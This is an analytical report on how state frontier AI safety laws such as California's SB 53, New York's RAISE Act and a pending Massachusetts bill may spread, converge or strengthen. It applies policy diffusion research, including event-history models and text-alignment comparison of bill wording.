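# Whether California's Frontier AI Rules Spread, Converge or Strengthen Across US States

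## How laws spread between US states, and the question about frontier AI

Three US states have passed laws on the most powerful artificial intelligence models. California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and the state amended it in March 2026. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. The three laws closely resemble each other, and each requires the largest AI companies to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

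A stricter bill is pending in a fourth state, Massachusetts. Its Senate has voted to make leading AI companies submit to independent reviews of their models' catastrophic risks at least once every 120 days. Massachusetts would be the first US state to require this, Ryan (2026) reported in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*. The bill may well fail. The House version has no AI provisions, and both chambers must agree on a text by 5 January 2027 or start again, according to Mendelsohn (2026) in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*.

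These laws reach few companies. They define a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on a "large frontier developer", a company that develops such models and has annual revenue above $500 million. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that one incident of a listed kind will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage.

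More states may copy California's frontier AI rules, and later versions may be stricter, or most states may settle on one weak version. Each of these has happened with state laws on other subjects, and political scientists have studied how since the 1960s.

### Influence or coincidence

Political scientists use the term policy diffusion when other governments' earlier choices influence a government's own choice of policy. *Four Ways We Can Improve Policy Diffusion Research* (Gilardi 2016) quotes a definition under which diffusion occurs when adoption by some governments changes the probability that the rest will adopt. Diffusion is therefore a process, while convergence is an outcome in which laws become more alike, and either can happen without the other.

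States can pass similar laws without copying each other, because they may be reacting to the same events. In April 2026, for example, the AI company Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, credits the episode with making even a deregulatory White House more concerned about safety. Legislators in any state could read the same news and draft a bill without looking at California's rules. Copying is generally hard to distinguish from independent action. *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (Volden, Ting and Carpenter, 2008) compares a mathematical model in which governments learn from each other's experiments with one in which they learn only from their own. The two versions produced such similar patterns that much of the accepted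 evidence for diffusion could have come from governments acting independently.

The case that California influenced other states' frontier AI laws is fairly good, though the dates complicate it. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), states that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. But New York's legislature passed its bill in June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law, so the original bill cannot have followed a California statute. The enacted SB 53 could still have influenced the text that New York's governor signed in December and the amendments of the following March. Legislators in both states also had an earlier California bill to draw on, the stricter SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024.

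### Four reasons to follow another government

Even if the influence is real, it matters why legislators follow, because some reasons lead to better laws than others. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, traced the spread of antismoking rules among the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000 and found evidence for each of four distinct mechanisms.

Learning means looking at how a policy turned out elsewhere. Gilardi lists three ways a policy can succeed: it meets its goals, officials manage to carry it out, or it keeps its political support. On frontier AI, only the politics has much of a record so far. Nobody can yet show that SB 53 has prevented a disaster, but legislators elsewhere can see that Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53. CSIS finds the same pattern across the states, where the heaviest proposals stalled and modest ones close to industry practice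 became law. Legislators can learn from this record which bills pass, and that would push copies toward milder rules whether or not those rules work.

Economic competition can discourage a government from adopting a policy, as when a town council would like to ban smoking in restaurants but expects diners to drive to the next town. It can also encourage adoption, since governments sometimes gain from matching their neighbours, as with roads that have to meet at the border. Both pressures are at work in Massachusetts. Ryan reports that Governor Maura Healey is trying to attract AI firms and left the Senate's safeguards out of her own economic development proposal. OpenAI, meanwhile, wants the states to adopt one uniform standard similar to the Illinois law.

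Imitation looks like learning from the outside, but it means copying a policy because of who adopted it and ignoring what happened afterward. Shipan and Volden's example is jumping off the garage roof because your older brother did. In their data, imitation appears as smaller cities adopting a smoking rule after the nearest bigger city had one. A legislator is imitating if they want a frontier AI law because California has one, in a state where nobody has asked what the California law achieves.

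Coercion comes mostly from the federal government. The threat of losing federal highway money made states lower their speed limits and raise their drinking ages. Washington can also use funding threats to discourage states from adopting laws, and its pressure on AI has been in that direction. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws.

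Imitation faded sooner than the other mechanisms. Larger cities learned better from others' experience, feared economic spillovers less and imitated less. This pattern may not hold for states adopting AI rules, because the evidence comes from cities, and antismoking rules had a long record of success to learn from. If it does hold, the three adopters so far are a poor guide to the rest, because California, New York and Illinois are all among the six most populous states. Smaller states would be more inclined to copy without much thought and more easily deterred by fear of economic spillovers.

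### The curve of adoption and the states that lead

Plot the number of states with a given law against time and the line often looks like a stretched letter S. A few states adopt slowly, then many adopt in quick succession, then the last ones trickle in. Gray (1973), in *Innovation in the States*, gave the curve a simple formula and tried it on twelve laws about education, welfare and civil rights:

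A(t+1) − A(t) = b × A(t) × (L − A(t))

Here A(t) is the share of states that have the law in year t, and L is the largest share that will ever adopt it. The number b measures how readily contact between a state with the law and a state without it leads to another adoption. Growth is slow at first because there are few adopters to copy, and slow at the end because few states are left to adopt. With b = 0.15, Gray's estimate for laws that required high-school teachers to hold a degree, and L set to all fifty states, the formula predicts about 0.4 new adoptions a year at three adopters, nearly two at twenty-five, and fewer than one at forty-five. Three frontier AI laws in ten months is a much faster start, but three data points are too few to fit a curve.

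The ceiling in Gray's formula, L, deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a law's adoption can closely follow an S-curve and still level off well short of all fifty states. By 1965 nineteen states had fair housing laws, and the formula put the ceiling at about 39 percent of states, roughly the share that already had them.

The formula fitted all twelve laws closely, but a straight line fitted nearly as well. The term for contact between states made a significant difference for only six laws, none of them a civil rights law. Gray also noted that the S shape has other explanations, such as many small, unrelated causes determining when each state adopts a law. An S-shaped curve is therefore weak evidence that states copied one another.

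*The Diffusion of Innovations among the American States* (Walker, 1969) started the study of how policies spread between states by asking which states adopt them first. Jack Walker ran an internship programme in Michigan's capital and noticed that lawmakers kept asking whether other states offered a precedent, as Baumgartner (2006) recounts in *The Diffusion of Innovations Among the American States*. Walker scored the states on how early they adopted 88 programmes. He pictured the result as a tree, with a few leaders at the trunk watching each other and the other states on branches, following the leader in their region.

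Gray concluded that a state's early adoption of laws on one subject is a poor guide to whether it will adopt early on another, even though Gray's overall ranking seems to fit the frontier AI pattern, with California and New York tied for first, Massachusetts third and Illinois sharing tenth. California was middling on civil rights, and South Dakota, last overall, was among the first ten states to adopt one law. Of the 66 pairings between the twelve laws, only eleven showed a correlation of 0.5 or more in the order in which states adopted, and sixteen were negative. Civil rights was the exception, with an average correlation of 0.67, against 0.17 for education.

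More recent work suggests that which states follow a leader has changed too. *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025) examines 602 state policies from the 1950s to 2020. Until about 2000, the best predictor that a state would adopt a policy was adoption by nearby states. Since then it has been adoption by states under the same party's control. In a simulation of a law that starts in California, the law moves through the West under the patterns of the 1990s. Under those of the 2010s it goes to Oregon, Washington and the Northeast, while Utah and Arizona become less likely to adopt it. Laws also spread faster now, but the gain comes from laws that reach eleven to twenty states in their first decade, and the share that passes twenty has not grown. DellaVigna and Kim stress that these are correlations, and their data end before any frontier AI law. Still,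 California, New York and Illinois all have Democratic governors and legislatures, as does Massachusetts, and on this evidence a first wave that stops at around fifteen or twenty states would not be surprising.

### Why states act before Congress does, and preemption

The Constitution leaves states a general power to protect their residents, so they can legislate on safety without federal permission. Justice Louis Brandeis gave the practice its slogan in 1932, when he wrote that a single state may "serve as a laboratory" for the country. On frontier AI, state legislators mostly describe themselves as filling a gap. Barry Finegold, the Massachusetts senator behind the pending provisions, says that regulating AI should be a federal priority but that states should step in with safeguards (Moberg 2026, *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*). Anthropic has likewise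 urged states to adopt more stringent rules for as long as no federal standard exists. Singer and colleagues argue that when legislators lack evidence, acting early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed, but a state law that forces companies to disclose what they know produces evidence for whoever legislates next.

The federal government can limit or end state regulation of a subject through preemption, in which a higher level of government displaces the law of a lower one on the same matter. Federal law can preempt state law, and state law can preempt a city's. Congress may set a minimum and let states exceed it, set a standard that nobody may exceed, or forbid state rules without replacing them. Shipan and Volden note that when city smoking rules grew stricter, the tobacco industry sought state laws that barred cities from going further. In 2025 Congress considered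 a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and dropped it. In March 2026 the White House again asked for preemption, this time through a light national framework that would displace existing and future state AI laws.

Congress does not wait for a set number of states to act, either. In *Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law*, Connor and Clauset (2018) followed 170 policies that began in the states, of which 81 became national through a statute, a court ruling or an executive order. On average, about 25 states had adopted a policy by the time it became national, but the numbers were spread almost evenly from one state to nearly fifty. Connor and Clauset could not predict which policies would become national much better than by guessing. Their count covers state policies that the federal government took up, not federal laws that only cancel state rules. Congress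 could therefore act when only three states have passed laws, and might still not act when twenty have.

### Three questions that can have different answers

Whether California's rules will spread involves three questions. The first is how many more states will pass a frontier AI law. The second is whether those laws will converge. Legislators who borrow a law usually change it, so more laws may not mean more similar wording and duties. The third is whether the laws will get stricter. They form a ratchet if each new or amended law is at least as strict as the one before, because the standard can then rise but not fall.

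If twenty states copied SB 53 nearly word for word, the law would spread widely and state rules would converge strongly, but the rules would be no stricter. California could instead tighten its own law every year while no other state acted. Because companies sometimes follow one large state's rule everywhere (the California effect), that might change their behavior more than twenty copies would. Gilardi reads the research as overwhelmingly against the uniform downward movement that a simple theory of competition predicts, in which states undercut each other to attract business. That evidence is still compatible with laws that settle at a low level and stay there.

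Within weeks, the Massachusetts negotiators could affect whether frontier AI rules spread, converge and strengthen. If they keep the Senate's independent reviews and Healey signs the bill, Massachusetts becomes the fourth state with such a law, the laws become less alike, and the strictest standard in the country rises. If they settle for an annual audit on the Illinois model, Massachusetts still joins, but the laws stay similar and the strictest standard does not change. If they drop the section, the number of states, the similarity of their laws and the strictest standard all remain as they were in July 2026.

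## How researchers detect and measure copying between states

Researchers can look for copying between states in the dates on which states act and the wording they use. For decades political scientists relied almost entirely on dates, but more recently they have begun to compare the text of bills by computer. For the frontier AI laws, wording already gives strong evidence that one Massachusetts bill came from California's law, but the three adoption dates so far are too few to support any estimate.

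### One row for each state and year

Before 1990, researchers explained the adoption of state laws either by comparing adoption dates with each state's traits, such as its wealth or politics, or by looking for regional clusters. Regional clusters don't establish copying, because neighbouring states resemble each other and may be responding to the same conditions. Comparing dates with traits means taking the traits from a single year, even when adoption took decades. Berry and Berry (1990), in *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations*, combined both explanations in one equation using event-history analysis, which estimates the chance that a state adopts a law in a given year if it has not already done so.

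The data set has one row for each state in each year. Each row records conditions in the state, the number of bordering states that already have the law, and a 1 if the state adopted that year or a 0 if it did not. A state that adopts in the fourth year contributes 0, 0, 0, 1 and then leaves the data, since it cannot adopt again. The states that remain in a given year form the risk set. The data begin when the first state adopts, and states that never adopt have a 0 in every row until the end.

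The hazard, h, is the probability that a state in the risk set adopts in that year. Researchers often model it as a logit:

ln( h / (1 − h) ) = a + b × (conditions in the state) + c × (neighbours with the law)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of adoption, which keeps h between 0 and 1 whatever the values on the right. Diffusion researchers care most about c. If c stays positive after the equation accounts for conditions in the state, adoption by neighbours seems to have its own effect.

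The following numbers are invented. Fifty states contribute 200 state-years and 25 adoptions, and a recession arrives after the law has begun to spread.

| Invented example | A neighbour has the law | No neighbour has the law |
|---|---|---|
| State has a budget shortfall | 16 adoptions in 80 state-years (20%) | 4 in 20 (20%) |
| State has no shortfall | 1 in 20 (5%) | 4 in 80 (5%) |
| All state-years | 17 in 100 (17%) | 8 in 100 (8%) |

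In the bottom row, states with an adopting neighbour adopt about twice as often as states without one, and a logit with only the neighbour variable gives c = 0.86. But within each upper row, having an adopting neighbour makes no difference, so c falls to zero once the equation includes the budget shortfall. The recession happened to come when many states already had adopting neighbours, so a researcher who left out the shortfall would have reported diffusion where there was none. The alarm over Mythos could distort a study of frontier AI laws in the same way.

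### What the lottery study found

New Hampshire started the first modern state lottery in 1964. Berry and Berry followed the 48 contiguous states from then until 1986, when 27 had a lottery. That gave 857 state-years, about 3 percent of which contained an adoption. They used a probit model, which is similar to a logit but uses the normal distribution to convert a summed score to a probability.

In an election year, a state with average income, finances and share of religious fundamentalists, and with two neighbours that run lotteries, has a score of about −1.72, which means a 4.2 percent chance of adopting a lottery that year. Each additional neighbour with a lottery adds 0.25 to the score. The chance is 1.3 percent with no such neighbours and 23.4 percent with six.

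Conditions within a state also mattered. States were most likely to adopt in an election year and least likely in the year after, and a larger fundamentalist population made adoption less likely. One party's control of the whole state government was associated with fewer adoptions, although Berry and Berry had expected it to make adoption more likely. They also concluded that neighbours matter more when a state is short of money and facing an election. That conclusion is weaker than it looks because the equation has no term for such combinations. The cumulative normal curve is steeper near its middle than in its tail, so anything that raises a low score makes every other factor look stronger.

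The main result held up when Mallinson and Jansa (2025), in *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?*, reran a simpler model on lottery data up to 2013, by which time 44 states had a lottery. The neighbour effect was smaller but still significant. Lotteries suit the method unusually well, however, because people drive across state borders to buy tickets, which gives the state they leave a reason to start its own lottery. Mallinson and Jansa also applied the model to 83 policies that at least 42 states eventually adopted, and the neighbour effect was statistically significant at some stage for only 22 of them. A frontier AI law is more likely to resemble the other 61, because people don't cross state lines to get a safer AI model.

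### Pairs of states and inferred networks

Researchers can also study pairs of states. In a pairwise, or dyadic, model, each row covers states A and B in one year, and the outcome is 1 if B moved its policy closer to A's. Researchers drop pairs in which neither state has the policy. This design can show whom states follow, for instance whether they prefer states with similar politics or states where the policy worked. *Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) cites Volden's study of children's health insurance, which coded state programmes on six features. Similar coding would suit frontier AI laws because it could record that a state copied California's reporting duties but not its penalties. The number of rows can mislead, though, because three adopters and 47 other states make 141 pairs but still only three states to follow.

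Both designs require the researcher to decide in advance which relationships between states might matter. *Persistent Policy Pathways* (Desmarais, Harden and Boehmke, 2014) instead infers the relationships from the order in which states adopted 187 policies. Its algorithm, NetInf, treats each policy as a cascade, a list of states with their adoption dates. It then searches for a limited set of one-way ties between states that accounts for as many adoptions as possible. A tie can account for an adoption if it links the state to an earlier adopter, but a long delay between the two adoptions counts against it. The algorithm adds a tie when one state adopts soon after another on many policies, not just on one.

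The researchers chose the number of ties and years of history that best predicted later adoptions. This gave 300 ties out of a possible 2,450, based on the previous 35 years, with an average delay of two years. Only 10 to 20 percent of the ties joined bordering states, but about 9 percent of all pairs of states share a border, so neighbours were still somewhat over-represented. This fits DellaVigna and Kim's finding that nearness was the best predictor before 2000. Florida ranked among the top five sources of policy in nearly every five-year period, well above its place in older rankings, because it was first with policies that New York and California never adopted.

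To check the network, Desmarais and colleagues searched newspapers for reports that one state had modelled a law on another's. The number of reports about a state correlated at 0.70 with the number of ties it sent out. New York and California raise that figure because they had about twice as many reports as any other state. On a logarithmic scale, which reduces their weight, the correlation is about 0.50.

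Boehmke, Brockway and colleagues assembled *SPID*, a database of 728 state policies, for studying how policies spread between states. *A diffusion network event history estimator* looks for ties between states within the event-history equation, so researchers no longer need separate tools. In principle, a network of these ties could forecast which states will follow California on frontier AI. But a tie shows only that one state has tended to adopt policies after another, and one based on 35 years of history may be out of date, because states have shifted towards following others of the same party since 2000.

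### Comparing the wording of bills

A law's adoption date doesn't show what the law contains. To learn some of this, researchers use computers to measure text reuse, the wording that bills share.

The simplest comparison counts the words two bills have in common and ignores their order. It can find bills on the same topic, but it cannot distinguish a copied clause from an original one on the same subject. Comparing n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, takes order into account. Two drafters working separately may well both write the two-word n-gram "catastrophic risk", but they will rarely write the same ten words in a row unless they share a source or a stock legal phrase.

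Exact runs break as soon as someone changes a word. Researchers therefore use the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which biologists developed in 1981 to match genetic sequences. It lays one text along the side of a grid and the other along the top, and fills each cell with a score:

H(i, j) = max{ 0, H(i−1, j−1) + s, H(i−1, j) − g, H(i, j−1) − g }

H(i, j) is the best score of any shared passage that ends at word i of one text and word j of the other. The value s is a reward if the two words match and a penalty if they differ, and g is the penalty for skipping a word. The zero restarts the score wherever it would turn negative, so unrelated text before a shared passage doesn't lower that passage's score. The highest score in the grid marks the end of the best shared passage, and the program traces back from there to find the beginning. Biologists call this local alignment because it scores the best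 shared passage rather than the whole documents.

Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014), in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, introduced the algorithm to political science to trace the origins of the Affordable Care Act. Formally, the 906-page law began as a six-page bill about mortgage help for service members, and the Senate replaced its entire text. The researchers split all 28,891 versions of bills from the 2009–10 Congress into 119,704 distinct sections. That made 7.2 billion possible pairs, so they filtered out those with too little in common and aligned the remaining 1.6 million. They found that the act contained many provisions from bills that had failed, including some by Republicans.

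One of these provisions, which gives nursing mothers breaks at work, closely matches part of a Senate bill that never left committee. The shared passage covers only 59 percent of the bill's section and 55 percent of the act's, so a method that scored whole sections for similarity could easily have missed the match.

Much of the text that bills share is not evidence that one state borrowed another's policy. Wilkerson and colleagues call such text boilerplate, and their examples include clauses that authorise spending, require reports or protect whistleblowers. Researchers have to remove it or reduce its weight. Kim, Griggs and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills*, deleted 26,055 of 175,736 subsections because their headings marked them as boilerplate. Such filters would need adjusting for frontier AI laws. SB 53's opening findings describe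 whistleblower protections as a key instrument of transparency, so a standard filter might remove provisions that another state copied from it.

DSSG's *Legislative Influence Detector (LID)*, a tool from a data-science fellowship, matched a 2015 Wisconsin bill against abortion after the 19th week to a 2012 Louisiana bill. The matching passages were almost identical, differing mostly in misspellings and formatting. Durusau quotes the tool's makers as saying it draws on more than 500,000 state bills and 2,400 model bills, the ready-made drafts that organisations offer to legislators.

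Linder and colleagues tested whether shared text is a good measure of policy similarity, using about 500,000 state bills from 2008 to 2015. Aligning every pair would have taken too much computing, so they compared each bill with the 500 that a search engine ranked as most similar. Three results supported the measure. Bills shared more text when their sponsors had similar ideologies, and when the National Conference of State Legislatures had listed them as covering the same policy. States also shared more text when a network inferred from adoption dates connected them, so the evidence from wording and dates broadly agrees. Across states, Republican legislators' bills resembled each other more than Democrats' bills did.

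Alignment still misses copying that rearranges or rephrases a clause. Kim and colleagues give the example of two wilderness bills in Congress that contain nearly the same provisions in a different order, which the algorithm would have trouble matching. They had people label 4,721 pairs of subsections on a five-step scale from unrelated to identical, then trained language models on the labeled pairs.

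### The definition of catastrophic risk in two states

California's law and a Massachusetts bill are an easy first example for the algorithm. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) is a database copy of the law enacted on 29 September 2025. The Massachusetts Senate's *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025), or S.2630, was filed nine days later, on 8 October. For illustration, a matching word scores +2 and a mismatched or skipped word scores −1.

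Both texts begin the definition of catastrophic risk with the same 64 words, up to the colon that introduces the types of incident. The score rises by 2 for each matching word and reaches the maximum of 128. All 55 overlapping ten-word sequences in the passage also match. The passage is hardly boilerplate, and two drafters working separately would be very unlikely to settle on 50 people, one billion dollars and the same three types of incident, in the same words.

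The penalties apply in another sentence, where SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send summaries of certain risk assessments to the Office of Emergency Services, while S.2630 requires them to send the summaries to the attorney general. The first eight words match, which brings the score to 16. The four words "Office of Emergency Services" are then compared with the two words "attorney general", and the two mismatches and two skipped words lower the score by 4, to 12. The next 37 words match and raise it to 86. It falls to 82 when the agency's name appears again, and the last five words bring it to 92, although a search for the exact sentence would have found no match.

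The alignment score is the same whichever text came first, so researchers need other evidence to tell which state copied. The dates and the drafting of the Massachusetts bill, S.2630, both point to California as the source. Most of the bill's AI provisions use California's term "subdivision", although the part that sets up a state fund uses "subsection". Partway through Section 2, the lettering restarts at (a) with no new heading, exactly where California's SB 53 begins a new section. The bill also changes the name of CalCompute, California's planned public computing cluster, to MassCompute.

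This is about the strongest evidence of copying possible, but it doesn't show why the drafters copied. Nobody could have learned in nine days how SB 53 worked in practice, but political learning and imitation are both possible.

A high score is also a poor guide to whether two laws are equally strict. Suppose Massachusetts had asked for those risk summaries every twelve months, where California asks for them every three. That one-word difference would lower the score only from 92 to 89, but developers would report a quarter as often. Local alignment also ignores text outside the shared passage, so a bill that copied SB 53 and added independent reviews every 120 days would score as high as a plain copy. Measuring text reuse can therefore show that state laws are converging in wording, but finding out whether the duties are converging or getting stricter requires reading the clauses.

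### When the shared source is not a state

No comparable study of frontier AI laws seems to exist yet. The nearest is *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), which covers the advice on AI that education departments in 35 states and Puerto Rico have issued to schools. The researchers traced citations and shared text across the 36 documents, which total 1,539 pages.

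Twenty-one of the 36 cite at least one other state, with 61 such citations in all. Only eight of these acknowledge taking something specific, as when Wisconsin marks material as borrowed from Washington. The rest are footnotes and reading lists. Oregon, North Carolina and Washington, which all published early, receive many of the citations. California published second, in September 2023, but only four states cite it. (The lead researcher helped write Washington's guidance.)

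Much of the shared text came from outside state government. TeachAI, a nonprofit initiative, published a template for school guidance that Wyoming used word for word and West Virginia and Utah adapted. Memon and colleagues counted 6,239 shared ten-word phrases, but these overlap, so the number of copied passages is far smaller. States in the same region were no more alike in their sources than distant states, and party control did not significantly affect which topics a document covered.

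Frontier AI laws may not spread in the same way as school guidance, which is not binding and meets less opposition than a law with million-dollar penalties. But the study shows how a common source can look like copying between states. A researcher who aligned Utah's guidance with Wyoming's would find matching passages even if neither department had read the other's document. The same could happen with frontier AI laws. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so two states that both turned industry practice into law could end up with similar duties and some of the same phrases. Two states' laws will also match each other if each state borrows from SB 53.

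### Why three adoptions are too few

Researchers cannot yet learn much about frontier AI laws from event-history analysis, because its estimates are unreliable when there are few adoptions. Even with plenty of adoptions, a positive neighbour effect does not prove that states influenced each other, as the model by Volden, Ting and Carpenter showed.

Mallinson and Jansa showed how unreliable early estimates can be by refitting the model for each of their 83 policies as adoptions accumulated. They started each series at the fifth year in which any state adopted, because in shorter windows the estimates swung wildly and the calculation failed for some policies. The estimated effect of neighbours kept changing substantially until about 20 states had adopted, and it sometimes gained or lost statistical significance even after that. Early results can also be accurate but temporary. An early study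 found that medical marijuana laws spread between ideologically similar states, but the pattern disappeared when the researchers added later adoptions. Mallinson and Jansa still want researchers to study AI policy while it spreads, as two 2024 papers did, but not to generalise from the first adopters.

All fifty states were at risk of adopting a frontier AI law in 2025, and two did. The remaining 48 were at risk in 2026, and one had adopted by early December. That makes three adoptions in 98 state-years, or 3.1 percent, almost exactly the rate in the lottery data. But the lottery data included 27 adoptions. All three states that adopted frontier AI laws had Democratic governors and legislatures, so a logit model would have no finite estimate for the effect of party. The best fit would push the probability of adoption toward zero in every state without a Democratic governor and legislature.

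The neighbour variable is no more reliable. Eight states border California or New York and were at risk in 2026, and none of them has adopted, so the logit's estimate for neighbours is minus infinity. If the governor of Massachusetts, one of the eight, signed a frontier AI law before the end of December, one of the eight state-years with an adopting neighbour would contain an adoption, against three of the 90 without. The estimate would then be about +1.4, meaning that the odds of adoption are about four times as high for states with an adopting neighbour.

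## Whether laws grow stricter as later states copy them

Political scientists call the changes legislators make to a borrowed law "reinvention", whether they make it stricter, weaker or merely different. Hansen, Jansa and Gray (2018), in *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, describe two rival expectations about the direction of these changes. One is that later adopters learn from earlier ones and add provisions, so laws become more comprehensive as they spread. The other, from a 1985 article by Clark, is that later adopters depart less from existing practice than the pioneers did, so laws become less comprehensive. A state that waited may well have had more doubters or stronger opponents, and the easiest way to get a bill past them is to drop the provisions that cost somebody money.

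In the early studies, a more comprehensive law was one that gave patients more say over their treatment or permitted more abortions, so it was not necessarily stricter. These studies test whether later laws go further in the direction the first law took. For frontier AI, that direction is more duties on developers, so going further would mean stricter laws.

### New laws and amended laws

States can raise the general standard by adopting stricter laws than earlier states did, or by strengthening laws they already have. Suppose five states adopt the same law, which scores 2 on a five-point scale of strictness. If one later amends its law to a 3 and another to a 4, the average rises to 2.6 and the highest score doubles, but a researcher who compares only the laws as first adopted will see no change. Alternatively, the first states could stay at 2 while later ones adopt laws that score 3 and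 4.

Most diffusion studies miss amendments because event-history data drop each state once it adopts a law. Amendments can still affect later adoptions, because a state that adopts later may copy the amended text.

### Early evidence that later laws go further

California passed the first living will law in 1976. It let patients sign a directive refusing life-sustaining treatment, but the directive applied only if they were terminally ill and death was imminent with or without the treatment, which made it much less useful. The law nevertheless became the template for the first generation of living will laws, according to *Advance Medical Directives in the Era of Health Care Reform*, an article from the bioethics centre CBHD.

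In a 1991 article, Glick and Hays coded the provisions of each living will law and counted how many appeared in earlier and later versions. They argued that the laws became more comprehensive over time, as legislators learned and added changes of their own. California's narrow template therefore spread first and grew broader later.

*Legislating Morality in the American States* (Mooney and Lee, 1995) examines the reform of abortion laws between 1966 and 1972, before the Supreme Court decided Roe v. Wade. It places each law on a Guttman scale of permissiveness, which ranks provisions so that a law with a more permissive one normally has all the less permissive ones too. A single number can therefore describe the whole law. Hansen and colleagues count this study, alongside Glick and Hays, as support for the learning view. Mooney and Lee's main conclusion, however, was that the politics of a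 moral issue resembles the politics of an economic one more than political scientists had supposed. The study also covers only seven years, which is a short period for judging a trend.

Hays (1996), in *Influences on Reinvention during the Diffusion of Innovations*, compared three policies: child abuse protections, compensation for crime victims and public funding of election campaigns. States with a greater social need for a policy tended to adopt less comprehensive versions than the pioneers had, possibly because a state with more crime victims, for example, would pay more to compensate them. Hays could not determine whether ideology or the legislature's resources mattered.

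These results may differ because living will laws cost states little, whereas victim compensation and campaign funding cost them a lot. Frontier AI laws fit neither case well because they cost states little but impose duties on a handful of companies that can afford to lobby.

### Which legislatures rewrite what they borrow

Hansen and colleagues instead studied why some legislatures change a borrowed law and others barely change it. They collected nearly 400 enacted texts on twelve policies that spread between 1982 and 2014, including stand-your-ground laws, which widen the right to use deadly force in self-defence. They scored each text from 0 to 100 on how closely its vocabulary matched that of the most similar earlier law. Because only adopters have a text to compare, the model first estimated whether a state would adopt a policy and then how much it would copy.

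Legislatures with longer sessions, higher pay and bigger staffs copied less. The model predicted a score about 21 points lower in California, which has the most professional legislature, than in New Hampshire, which has the least. With a second index of professionalism, the gap was 14 points. When staff spending, session length and salary were included in one equation, only staff spending was statistically significant, and each extra $100,000 per legislator was associated with a score 3.9 points lower. That result was not significant in a version of the model with weaker assumptions about the data, and Hansen and colleagues call it suggestive.

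Legislators can copy errors when they don't have time to read closely. Missouri's governor vetoed a bill that cited the wrong federal statute, a mistake legislators had copied from a model bill. Across the twelve policies, having a model bill raised the similarity score by about nine points.

Oklahoma's 2011 stand-your-ground law scored 88 for similarity to Florida's 2005 law, making it a near copy by this measure. But Oklahoma had extended the protection to people who use deadly force at work, a large expansion that took only a few words. Well-staffed legislatures are better able to make such changes, whether they expand a law or weaken it.

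Hansen and colleagues also found that later adopters copied more, which they read as convergence after an early period of experiment. Some of this increase comes from the method. The twentieth state to adopt has nineteen earlier laws that its text might closely match, while the second has only one, and first adopters received a score of zero. The increase is therefore weaker evidence of converging wording than it first appears.

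The first three frontier AI laws appear to have come from legislatures that are unusually able to write their own text. California's is the most professional, Illinois's is well above average, and New York's has no limit on its sessions. States with less staff would probably copy more, so their choice of text to copy would matter a great deal. *Complexity, resources and text borrowing in state legislatures* (Jansa and Hansen, 2020) examined 18 policies and found that states reinvent complex policies more. Frontier AI laws are complex, which is a reason to expect somewhat more variety among them.

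Politics also affects which states write new provisions and which borrow them. *Policy Inventing and Borrowing among State Legislatures* (Parinandi, 2020) tracked hundreds of provisions in state laws on renewable electricity. A government's ideology strongly predicted whether it wrote original provisions, while legislators at risk of losing their seats tended to borrow existing ones. If the same holds for AI, a new duty on developers is more likely to come from a committed majority with safe seats than from a closely divided legislature.

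Some evidence suggests that heavily copied laws work less well. Route Fifty (2022), a news outlet for state and local officials, covered Jansa's later research on laws about vaping, school bullying and organ donation. Heavier copying was associated with about 12 percent less success, as measured by health surveys and donor registrations. Jansa stressed that a state gets most of the benefit from having the policy at all.

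### When a weak first law blocks a stronger one

The clearest evidence against the idea that laws grow stricter as later states copy them comes from rape law reform. McMahon-Howard (2011), in *Does the Controversy Matter?*, recorded every change states made to these laws between 1970 and 2006. Writing the statutes in gender-neutral terms and dropping the requirement that a victim resist provoked little dispute. The two controversial reforms were redefining rape to include other forms of sexual assault and adopting a strong "rape shield" law, which bars nearly all use of a victim's sexual history in court.

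States that had already passed a weaker version of a controversial reform were much less likely to pass the strong one. Each earlier partial reform cut the likelihood of redefining rape by 78 percent and of passing the strong shield law by 89 percent. One earlier partial reform would lower a 10 percent chance of passing the strong shield law in a given year to about 1 percent. For the uncontroversial reforms, earlier partial versions had no significant effect.

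California also supplied the weak template for shield laws. In 1974 Michigan passed the first strong shield law, which spread through the East, and California passed the first weak one, which spread through the West. Eight western states, including California, passed weak versions between 1974 and 1977 and still had no strong law in 2006.

McMahon-Howard argues that legislators treat a partial reform as a compromise that satisfies campaigners without upsetting their opponents, and then avoid revisiting the issue. People may also believe that the weak law has solved the problem. Once attitudes had improved, many might have trusted judges to protect victims, which would make a stricter rule harder to justify. McMahon-Howard advises campaigners to hold out for the stronger law when the subject is controversial.

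The statistics cannot rule out that strong opposition to reform made states more likely both to pass a weak law first and to refuse a strong one later, in which case the weak law itself was not an obstacle. The model controls for ideology, public opinion and several other conditions, but it does not directly measure how hard opponents fought. The pattern does not hold for every subject. Earlier research that McMahon-Howard cites found that weak hate crime laws also made strong ones less likely, but that partial voting rights for women had no effect on the adoption of full suffrage.

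Frontier AI rules are controversial, and SB 53 looks like a compromise, since it followed the veto of a stricter bill. If the rape law findings carry over, California, New York and Illinois will find it harder to require independent evaluation than a state with no frontier AI law. Massachusetts has no such law now, but it would lose that advantage by passing a milder one.

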